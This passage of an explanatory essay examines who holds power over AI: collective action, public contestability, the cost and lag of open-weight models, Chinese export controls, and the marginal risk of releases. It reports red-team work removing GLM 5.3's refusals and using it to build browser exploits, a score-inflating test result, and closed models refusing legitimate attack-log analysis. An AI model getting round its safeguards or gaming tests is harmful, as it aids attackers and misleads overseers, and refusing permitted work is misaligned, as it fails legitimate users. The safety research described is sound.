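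In experiments for *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Vincent and colleagues found that a second group could reduce the first one's effectiveness by as much as 75%, even though neither meant to interfere with the other. Groups therefore have a reason to talk to each other before they act. *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the theory to the realistic case where members don't follow the plan perfectly. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives limits that a group can calculate when it knows only part of what the others are doing.

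A firm can also respond to collective action by changing how it trains its system. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (2024) shows that a group's success depends on the training method. Some firms train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. According to *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), this makes collective action harder, so a firm could weaken its users' collective power even while it genuinely protects their privacy.

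*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members of a collective can pool their data to work out which strategy is likely to succeed, and suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. But nearly all research in this area uses theory or simulations, and it mostly concerns systems that classify or recommend things. It doesn't establish that half a per cent of ChatGPT's users could change its behaviour in the same way.

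### Making companies answer

Strikes, boycotts and coordinated action over data take a lot of effort, and people may have to start again with the next dispute. Cohen and Suzor want to make it easier for the public to challenge AI companies routinely. They call this public contestability and think it requires the power to organise, a separation of powers, and independent information.

Existing procedures mostly deal with individual complaints. Someone can appeal the removal of a post, or in some countries ask a human to review an automated decision, but a thousand people with the same grievance often have to complain one at a time. Class actions can fail because each person must show a specific injury, or because the likely damages are too small to interest a lawyer. Cohen and Suzor propose letting groups bring complaints together and take part in writing the rules.

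A separation of powers here means that nobody in a company should be able to make and carry out every important decision unchecked. Government customers could put conditions in their contracts, and data cooperatives could enforce limits on how a company uses their members' data. Auditors, safety staff and engineers with professional duties could check managers from inside, but they also need protection from dismissal. In 2023, volunteer moderators on Reddit closed their forums to protest against new charges for its API. Reddit depended on their unpaid work, but it also controlled their positions and removed some of them.

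Organised pressure is more useful when combined with independent inspection. Claimants who compare letters from an agency may suspect a pattern, but the agency can dismiss it as coincidence. If an inspector published evidence of the pattern, the claimants could take it to a court or a newspaper.

The campaign against Australia's robodebt scheme shows how organised pressure can succeed. From 2015, the government used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The system spread each person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, so people with irregular work could get bills for money they didn't owe. Cohen and Suzor describe how complaints, social media campaigns, press coverage that began with a whistle-blower, class actions and official inquiries exposed the scheme. In 2019 the government conceded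 in court that one woman's debt was unlawful, and it later agreed to repay or cancel more than A$1.7 billion of such debts.

Robodebt was much simpler than a modern AI model, and a court could understand what was wrong with it. But the claimants had as little to withhold as the woman in the benefits case. They won because courts and parliament had power over the agency, and enough people kept asking them to use it. This took several years, and many people paid the money the agency demanded in the meantime.

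### Who joins?

Even when pressure would work, each person may prefer to let others do it. Hardt and colleagues adapt a standard economic model of this problem. If joining costs a fraction c of the benefit a member gets from success, and outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit, then joining pays for a selfish person only when the chance of success, S(α), is greater than c / (1 − γ). Suppose success is worth £100 to a member, joining costs £10, and outsiders get 80% of the benefit. Joining then pays for everyone once the group has more than a 50% chance of success, and the group can keep growing without further help. Reaching that point is difficult, though a charity or union might cover the early costs.

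In the model, however, a purely selfish person would never join if non-members got the whole benefit too. For example, if the agency stops penalising gaps in work histories, every claimant gains, including those who did nothing. Real people also act from loyalty, anger or a sense of fairness, and unions add strike pay and rules against working during a strike. Loosely connected app users have few of these supports, which may be one reason boycotts often fade.

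### Data and workers that companies no longer need

A data strike can withhold only what a company doesn't already have. Its models have already learned from years of people's writing, and it may hold copies of much of it. It can also train on text from other models, as a White House official accused Moonshot of doing with Claude. Withholding ordinary prose therefore gives people little leverage. Groups that control recent medical records, specialist work or reports of new events should have more, because these are harder to replace.

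Workers could also lose bargaining power as models improve. The writers' strike worked partly because the models of 2023 couldn't produce a script that a studio would want to film. If a later model can, studios will be able to hold out for longer, and the engineers who build the models could eventually lose leverage in the same way. The people most afraid of this therefore have a reason to secure protections in contracts and laws while they still have bargaining power. Laws need people who can get them enforced, so these protections may only delay the loss of power if human labour loses most of its value.

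### Pressure from a loud minority

The résumé experiment should worry supporters as well as encourage them. If 500 users out of 100,000 can steer a system, so can a different 500 with worse aims, and the other users have no say. In 2016, a loosely organised group on Twitter got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist abuse within a day of its launch. Another problem, which Cohen and Suzor note, is that companies tend to listen more to groups that represent major sources of revenue. Benefit claimants usually wouldn't be among them.

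Cohen and Suzor think coordination is normal in politics but is a problem when it is hidden. They would let any group that meets objective criteria use formal channels, instead of leaving companies to invite the groups they like. This should help, but an open and well-organised minority can still get its way at the expense of people who are busy, ill or unaware of the dispute. Requiring majority support, however, would have been disastrous for the victims of robodebt, because most of their fellow citizens had never received a bill.

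A mini-public, acting as an independent panel, could help to judge whether a demand is fair. Organised claimants could threaten legal action unless the agency accepted the panel's ruling on how it flags claims, and the panel would have no reason to favour the side that had campaigned hardest.

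## Do model weights give their holders power?

Someone who holds the weights of a good model is supposed to have no need for strikes or boycotts, which take a lot of work. If her provider cuts her off, she can keep using her own copy, but only if she has a machine that can run it. Such a machine can cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to a few million.

### What it takes to run a copy

Every number in a model takes up memory. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, but users can round them to 4 bits, which usually costs a little accuracy and saves three quarters of the space. Since a byte is eight bits, the weights need:

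memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 120 billion parameters therefore needs 60 GB at 4 bits. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is about this size and fits on one accelerator (a specialised chip for AI) with 80 GB of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), so its weights need 1,400 GB at 4 bits, which takes 18 of those accelerators.

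Eighteen accelerators would hold only the model file. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, and much more for long documents. NeuronFeed, an AI news site, reports that serving K3 takes at least eight machines with eight accelerators each, or 64 in total.

An 80 GB Nvidia H100 accelerator cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, which a law firm or a farmers' cooperative could afford. A hobbyist could instead buy Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory that went on sale in October 2025 for $3,999 and can run a 120-billion-parameter model slowly. The woman on a disability benefit probably can't afford even the desktop. At the H100's price, eighteen accelerators would cost $540,000 and 64 would cost $1.92 million, not counting electricity and engineers. A bank, a university or a large city could pay that.

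The cheaper model is also considerably weaker. gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150, and Kimi K2.6, a much larger open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. Better small models have appeared since gpt-oss-120b, but the large ones have improved too. So when people say that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones, they usually mean models that hardly anyone can run at home.

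### Renting a hosted copy

Someone who can't buy 64 accelerators can pay a hosting company to run K3. The host spreads the cost of the hardware over thousands of customers, and several hosts can offer the same open-weight model. If a legal-aid charity's host triples its price, the charity can move to another host and keep the model its staff have already tested on housing cases. With a closed model, it might have to switch to a different model and test everything again.

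The charity still depends on whichever host it uses, much as it would on a closed model's provider. The host can also run the model badly, for instance by rounding its weights too coarsely. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that faults at hosting companies may make open models look worse in tests than they are. theCUBE Research, an industry analyst firm, gives open weights 8 out of 10 for operational control, but adds that a customer without the skill to run them may end up handing that control to a managed service.

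Even companies that could run their own models often don't. Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report found that 79% of the more than 950 developers surveyed used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, the firm that ran the survey, blamed the gap on missing infrastructure and immature tools. Large companies were hardly more likely than small ones to deploy open models, so money can't be the only obstacle.

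A company with good engineers can gain a lot from running open models. UC Today recounts Mozilla's example of Stripe, a payments company that cut the cost of running its models by 73% after moving to open models on vLLM, a free program for serving them. But Stripe also needed only a third as many accelerators as before, which suggests that it was already running models itself. If so, much of the saving came from better software, and the example is weak evidence of what a company gains by leaving a closed provider.

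### When four months matter

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a main estimate, dated 29 May 2026, that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag had not changed much.

The scores are imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, about 148 to 159, includes GPT-5.5's score of 158. The lag also varies by task. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the gap may be almost twice as large on the private ones, which developers can't practise on. If that applied to Epoch's average, the lag would be closer to eight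 months.

K3 came out after Epoch's estimate and seems to have narrowed the gap for a while. NeuronFeed reports that K3 scored 57 on another index in July 2026, when the leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 61. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then. These comparisons all date a closed model from its public release, although its maker's staff may have used it for months before that.

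Whether this matters depends on what a person needs protection from. The claimant wants a letter that cites the right rule and meets the deadline. A model that could write that letter in March can still write it in September, whatever OpenAI has released in between. The claimant, the hospital that drafts discharge letters, and someone who wants to translate a banned article without a company seeing it all need a model that is good enough and that they know will still be available.

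A model's relative strength matters when the other side also uses AI. Suppose a landlord with a thousand tenants uses the best closed model to argue over repairs and deposits, and the tenants use K3. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on professional tasks graded by experts, according to NeuronFeed. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. If each tenant had one dispute and the results followed the same odds, the landlord would win about 630 and the tenants 370, though a grader's preference isn't a legal victory. The landlord would see the advantage in his accounts, even if a single tenant might never notice it.

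A task can also change from one kind to the other. If the benefits agency buys a model that finds weaknesses in appeals, last year's letter may no longer be good enough. The lag therefore matters less to people who want privacy and continuity than to people who fear an opponent with the best AI, who include most of those who worry about control through AI. If progress sped up, the same four-month lag would leave this second group further behind.

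### A third of the work and 4% of the money

Supporters of open weights often cite usage figures, most of which come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many competing models. OpenRouter counts tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A Mozilla opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites OpenRouter's own study for the early figures. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) analyzes about six trillion tokens a day in the spring, and NeuronFeed covers July.

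| Period | Open share of tokens on OpenRouter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1–2% | Fortune |
| Mid-2025 | nearly 30% | Fortune |
| Late 2025 | about a third | NeuronFeed |
| March 2026 | 40% | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| Mid-June 2026 | 60% | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| July 2026 | more than half | NeuronFeed |

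The March and June figures count laboratories instead of models. If Alibaba is classed as an open laboratory, for example, its closed models count as open too.

OpenRouter's customers are also an unrepresentative sample of AI users. They are developers who like to compare models and switch, so they probably care more about price than most people. The sample excludes everyone who uses the ChatGPT app and every company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes open models look more popular than they are. But it also excludes people who run a model on their own machines, and the case for open weights is mainly about them.

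Mozilla's report says that open models do roughly a third of real-world AI work but earn only 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same 4% from the report but puts the share of tokens at 20%, so the two probably use different periods or measures. NeuronFeed says open models typically cost about a third as much as comparable closed ones. At that price, open models would earn about 14% of the revenue with a third of all tokens, or about 8% with a fifth. To earn only 4%, they would have to sell for between a sixth and a twelfth of the closed price. Alternatively, the usage and revenue figures may cover different markets.

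Open models' low share of revenue benefits users in one way, because they keep the money. UC Today cites an estimate by Nagle and Yue that businesses could save another $24.8 billion a year by using open models more. But if developers earn very little from customers, they need to fund the next model by making money in some other way, or by finding a government or a richer company that wants the models to exist. Their users then depend on that sponsor's reasons for paying.

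### Who owns everything else?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* that openness can entrench the largest companies. They grant that open models can offer transparency and are easier to reuse and extend. But people who build on these models still need computing power, data, skilled workers and a way to reach customers, and a few companies control much of this. A company that publishes a model also gets unpaid help, because outsiders find the model's faults, write tools that suit the company's systems and learn skills that make them useful future hires.

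The farmers' cooperative could download a free model and retrain it on the members' harvest records. It would probably rent AI chips from a company like Amazon, which bought them from Nvidia, and offer the finished adviser through Apple's or Google's app store. These companies get paid whichever model the farmers choose, and cheap models may bring them more customers.

This shows that open weights don't remove other kinds of power, but not that the farmers would be better off without open weights. With a closed model, they would rely on the same chips and app stores, and also on the model's maker. The argument is stronger against companies that use openness as a reason to avoid regulation. A regulator who accepts that a downloadable model has made the market competitive may see no need to regulate the owners of the chips, clouds and app stores.

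Mozilla's report also supports Krikorian's claim that power has moved from the model to the harness, the software around it. Changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model, and users approve up to 93% of an AI agent's requests by default. Someone who owns the weights but approves that many requests lets whoever wrote the harness decide most of what the model does with her files. But a harness is ordinary software that a small team can write and programmers can read, so it should be easier to stop depending on a harness than on the few companies that can train a leading model. Moving years of stored notes and settings to a new harness may be harder.

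### Countries that build on someone else's model

Many governments are in a similar position to the farmers, though they have far more money. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, of which 50 are language models. Of the 40 language models whose developers disclose how they built them, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an open-weight model, and four did both. Without open weights, more than half of the 40 would have needed a different approach.

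The existing model is increasingly Chinese. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that total downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in the summer of 2025, and that by March 2026 the gap was more than 400 million. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen as its base. Rakuten launched Japan's largest model in March 2026 with some government money. People who looked at its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

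The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese models would replace one dependency with another. Lawfare compares these models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to countries such as Ethiopia. It took Ethiopia years and a second, competing Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. On this view, free weights bring the supplier customers, who then need everything that goes with the weights.

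The comparison is useful, but a telecoms supplier can stop maintaining a network or sending spare parts, while DeepSeek can't disable a model on a Japanese server. DeepSeek can still withhold its next model, as Meta did when it kept Muse Spark closed.

### The next release

People who rely on open weights therefore need to ask who will publish the next model, and few candidates exist now. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written in the summer of 2026, says that Chinese laboratories supply practically all up-to-date open language models. That spring, Alibaba had kept its best model closed for the first time, apparently for business reasons.

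DeepSeek looked more dependable. In July 2026, according to Russian-language accounts cited in Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, its founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that the company would open even its strongest models. On 3 December it published a risk policy that allows it not to. The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out its three levels:

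- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the best open-weight model but is below the world frontier. Before any release, DeepSeek must check it against its "red lines", reduce the risks and give explicit approval. Before it publishes the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages.
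- **L3:** The model equals or beats the world frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show, and record, an adequate safety margin.

The company compares models separately in each area of risk (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026), so a model with average overall scores could still reach L3 for hacking. Approval for the website or API doesn't include approval for download.

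This is a sensible safety policy, and it resembles what Dario Amodei asked for in July. It also shows how little the holders of DeepSeek's earlier models can count on. Without the extra checks, DeepSeek may publish only the weights of models weaker than an open one that people already have. Any release that would reduce the frontier lag needs the company's approval. An ethics committee set up by DeepSeek oversees the policy and has at least seven members, who may include outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and it hasn't announced that it will close any particular model.

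The Chinese government could also decide the matter. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public release. On 16 October the government proposed new export controls, which CNAS saw as a possible turn away from its long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft covers the core technology of models with at least two trillion parameters, such as K3, and of models ranked among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The reports differ on whether these limits apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category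 covering information that affects national security.

The draft may be mild, since it exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. But companies already have to register some deals before they export anything on the list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that these are deals to sell a technology abroad, license it to foreigners or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, and that the ministry can add other cases later. It is less clear how these rules would apply to a file that anyone can download.

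According to Shivam, the ministry said that foreigners could go on using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. So if the controls stopped new releases, people abroad would still have AI, but a Chinese company could cut them off at any time, by choice or on its government's orders. The older models they had downloaded would become less useful for competing against people with newer ones.

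### Public AI

In reply, supporters of "public AI" want governments to pay for computing power that universities or other public bodies would use to build and run models. People would then get open weights from an institution whose job is to provide them, instead of waiting for companies to be generous.

Switzerland has a working example in Apertus, which two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data, so Apertus is open-source AI in the strict sense. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the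 Swiss state, offers a hosted version to businesses. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model needs 35 GB of memory and fits on one accelerator, while the smaller one needs 4 GB and can run on an ordinary laptop.

Apertus was well behind the best closed models from the start. A shortage of computing power explains some of this gap, but perhaps less than one might expect. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for the larger version of Apertus. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about ten times as many, though it labels this estimate speculative. But it estimates only 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model, which scored 148 on the ECI. Moonshot got a much stronger model out of a similar amount of computing, so a public laboratory also needs good methods and experienced staff, whom it would have to pay enough to keep. It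 would still buy its chips from a company like Nvidia, as the Swiss centre did.

A public body could still be useful by hosting a model rather than training one. If a city of 500,000 people bought the 64 accelerators for K3, they would cost $3.84 per resident at the price assumed above. Running them would add to that cost, and they couldn't serve everyone at once, but the claimant could write her appeal at the library with a much better model than she could run at home. If Moonshot never published another model, the library could keep using K3 while the city looked for an alternative.

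People who fear their government may not want it to run their AI. A city that hosts the model could log residents' questions or block those that embarrass the mayor. Publishing the weights helps because a later government can't recall them, and a university or charity can host the same model. A library offering the model would also need a rule against keeping people's questions, and someone outside the city government to check that it followed the rule. Public AI then gives people two protections against control, a copy of the model they could take elsewhere and some say over the institution that runs it.

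### Prices, terms and refusals

If open weights give people power over the makers of closed models, those makers should treat their customers better where a good open alternative exists. Prices are the easiest thing to check. Mozilla reports that the cost of using open models has fallen by up to 50 times in three years, but hardware and software have also improved, and closed companies compete with each other. A better test would use K3, whose weights Moonshot released on 27 July 2026. It would compare closed models' prices before and after the release, both for tasks K3 does well, such as coding, and for tasks where it lags. If only the coding prices fell, K3 would be a likely cause.

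Terms matter at least as much to people who fear being cut off. Researchers could record how long companies keep customers' data, how much notice they give before retiring a model, and whether they reserve the right to change a model without telling customers. Competition may have improved OpenAI's terms in early 2025. DeepSeek's R1 showed users its full reasoning, and within about three weeks OpenAI had given non-paying users a reasoning model, o3-mini, and begun to show more of its reasoning. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, a month before R1 came out, so R1 can't explain all of this.

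To test whether open models affect refusals, researchers could send closed models the same legitimate but sensitive requests every month, including attack logs like the ones Hugging Face needed to analyse. If a provider and its rivals became more willing to help soon after a capable open model appeared, that would be evidence that customers' ability to leave had influenced them. China's export controls might provide another test. If the controls stop new open models from being released abroad, closed companies will face less competition. Their prices and terms should then get worse if that competition was restraining them.

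All these tests concern customers, and the claimant isn't a customer of the company whose model flagged her. Open weights could help her if they let the agency's critics run the same model and show a court what it does. To find out, someone would have to compare how many people got wrong decisions reversed at agencies that use open-weight models and at agencies that use closed ones.

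## Does wide access protect more people than it endangers?

If anyone can download a capable model, the claimant's lawyer can use it to check the agency's decisions, and a criminal can use it to steal the agency's files, including her medical records. Both sides accept this. They disagree about whether a release prevents more harm than it causes, and they often fail to address each other's arguments because they count effects that would have occurred without the release.

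### Counting only what a release changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what attackers could already do with search engines, closed models and older tools. A fraudster who already writes convincing emails gains little from a model that writes more of them. To apply the test, an assessor names the threat, then works out how much of that harm already happens and how well existing defences cope. She looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how hard the addition would be to defend against, and states her assumptions. Most of the earlier misuse studies the paper examines skipped some of these steps.

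The same rule should apply to benefits, which gives:

net protection = harm that defenders prevent only because they have the weights − harm that attackers do only because they have the weights

The effect of releasing an open-weight model depends on what attackers and defenders could have done without it. Suppose attackers use a new model in 1,000 break-ins and defenders use it to stop 5,000. If the attackers could have managed 900 of their break-ins with older tools, and the defenders could have stopped 4,950 of the 5,000 with a closed model, the release has caused 100 break-ins and prevented 50, even though the totals favor the defenders.

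Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that it's hard to agree on what would have happened without a release. A new open-weight model that only matches a closed one can still help criminals a great deal if the closed model's provider serves only vetted customers. Comparing each release with the previous one can also mislead. If ten releases in a row each make attacks 10% more effective, every increase looks minor, but together they make attacks about 2.6 times as effective. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

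### A release that nobody can take back

A provider loses its controls over a model when it publishes the weights, so it can't correct a mistaken release. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of preventing ten serious break-ins a year, on balance, and a 10% chance of causing 50 a year. A year's experience would show which is true. Over ten years, the expected results are:

| Choice | Break-ins prevented, on average |
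|---|---|
| Release now, and withdraw the model after a year if it does harm | 85 |
| Wait a year, and release only if the model does good | 81 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 40 |

Publishing the weights is the third choice. It does more good than harm on average, but waiting does better.

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. A provider can watch how customers use a hosted version, but it can't observe what defenders without accounts would have done with the weights. Waiting also achieves little if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. Supporters of release are right that delay does harm, which here is an average of nine break-ins in the first year.

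### How long defenders have

The lag between closed and open-weight models also matters because defenders can use the best closed models to fix faults before attackers get an open-weight model that can find them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

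AISI gave GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM 5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. It did less well at long attacks on simulated company networks. In one attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, none with active defenders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM 5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from February.

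A head start of a few months is enough for some defenders. Suppose the maker of a payroll program uses a closed model to find a fault in April and issues a fix in June, and an open-weight model that can find the same fault appears in August. A bank that updates its software every month will already have the fix, but a town council that next updates in March will be exposed for seven months. Having the weights wouldn't help the council much, since the fix is already available and the council hasn't installed it.

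This is one reason to doubt that equal tools produce equal protection. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard all of them. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. But one repair to a widely used program can protect millions of people, and attackers can't undo it.

### GLM 5.3

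In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave only selected defenders access to it. In a July study, AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would match such advances. In August, Z.ai released GLM 5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

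Anthropic published its tests of GLM 5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model significantly increases the abilities available to malicious hackers. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes the experiments, which took place in isolated environments. In one, models tried to exploit weaknesses in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM 5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. In another, a researcher supervised GLM 5.3 for less than an hour over a day. The model found unknown faults in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers reported the faults to the browser's maintainer.

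Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The 100% result came from a copy of GLM 5.3 that they had altered to stop it from refusing requests. Kumari reports that other developers released altered copies within days of the model's launch.

Critics point out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that the company sells closed models and is considering a stock market listing. It also calls the result about altered copies unsurprising, since such copies of open-weight models are common, and says running one at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk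 as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's position with that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who also has a commercial interest.

CAISI had already called GLM 5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, about four months behind the American frontier, so the finding about its abilities doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it also serves American companies that want to use these models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a separate, less alarming test by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM 5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios. The article also explains that memorised code can distort scores for finding bugs, because a model that remembers the repaired version of a program may identify the fault without having discovered it.

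The hardware objection is a good answer to fears of a lone teenager with a laptop, but it is weaker against a criminal gang, which can rent machines or pay for them with earlier ransoms. Tse and colleagues warn that a skilled team can also remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't remove them themselves. Fasano's team got a working attack from the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash for $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices, starting from public information about two known faults.

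So GLM 5.3 probably adds a lot to the abilities of a criminal whom Anthropic would never have given Mythos Preview. But these experiments measure what a model can do and don't count attacks on real victims.

They also don't count the attacks that GLM 5.3 prevents. The reporters Baptista and Chen recount Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control those tools. The defenders Anthropic selected used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those discoveries show how useful such a model can be, but they didn't require open weights. The added benefit of open weights comes from people left out of programmes like Anthropic's, such as a volunteer who maintains a scheduling program for hundreds of clinics, or Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to GLM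 5.2 in July after closed models blocked them. If closed companies admitted many more of these people, the case for publishing the most capable hacking models would be considerably weaker.

### Biology is different

A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days and send the fix to everyone, but Dario Amodei argues that biological defences take years. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to millions of people. If he's right, a model that helps both sides equally could still give attackers a head start of years.

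The best evidence on whether AI gives novices such help comes from a randomised laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks resembling steps in the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it, so there was no significant difference on the trial's main outcome.

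The result is reassuring about those models, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded instead of four, which would have been twice as many as in the other group, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly so on any of them. The trial can't show how much a newer model would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist. It would have to be repeated with current models and more people.

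Results from written tests are more worrying. Zhang describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models came within five points of estimated expert performance. OpenAI concluded that a release could add to biological risk but published the model anyway. This was defensible in terms of marginal risk, because other open-weight models had similar scores. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that knowing the answers doesn't make someone good at laboratory work, though better models may eventually coach people through it.

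A company has to decide whether to publish a model's weights without being sure that the model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." In the same month as the trial, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that its Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

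### Safeguards that survive a download

A safeguard that users couldn't remove would make this decision much easier. But Tse and colleagues report that the cheap retraining that undoes a model's refusals can often also recover knowledge its developer tried to erase. Some tests have also made safeguards look more durable than they were.

Researchers have had more success by removing dangerous material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of dangerous text, and filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks. But these models had only about 7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it later, for example by connecting it to a collection of scientific papers. And nobody knows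 exactly which training material produces which ability.

Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A coding assistant can work without information on modifying biological viruses, but it has to recognise faulty code to repair it, and the same skill can be used to find faults to exploit. Other researchers are trying to put dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model, which the developer could withhold at release, but so far they have shown this only at small scale. Encryption that would let a model run only with permission is no more developed, and it would return control to whoever grants the permission.

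### Should people wait for a warning?

If safeguards aren't ready and the evidence is uncertain, governments could restrict open weights now or wait until something goes wrong. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for waiting, even though he expects things to go wrong. He thinks democracies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after a small one. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars' worth of damage with open-weight models, and governments to act long before the internet collapses. He expects the same pattern with biological weapons. Most bioterrorist attacks have killed nobody, and he thinks AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Someone's anthrax letters might then kill two people instead of one, which he thinks would be enough to cause a panic. He thinks campaigning for a ban before then would use up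 political goodwill and fail anyway.

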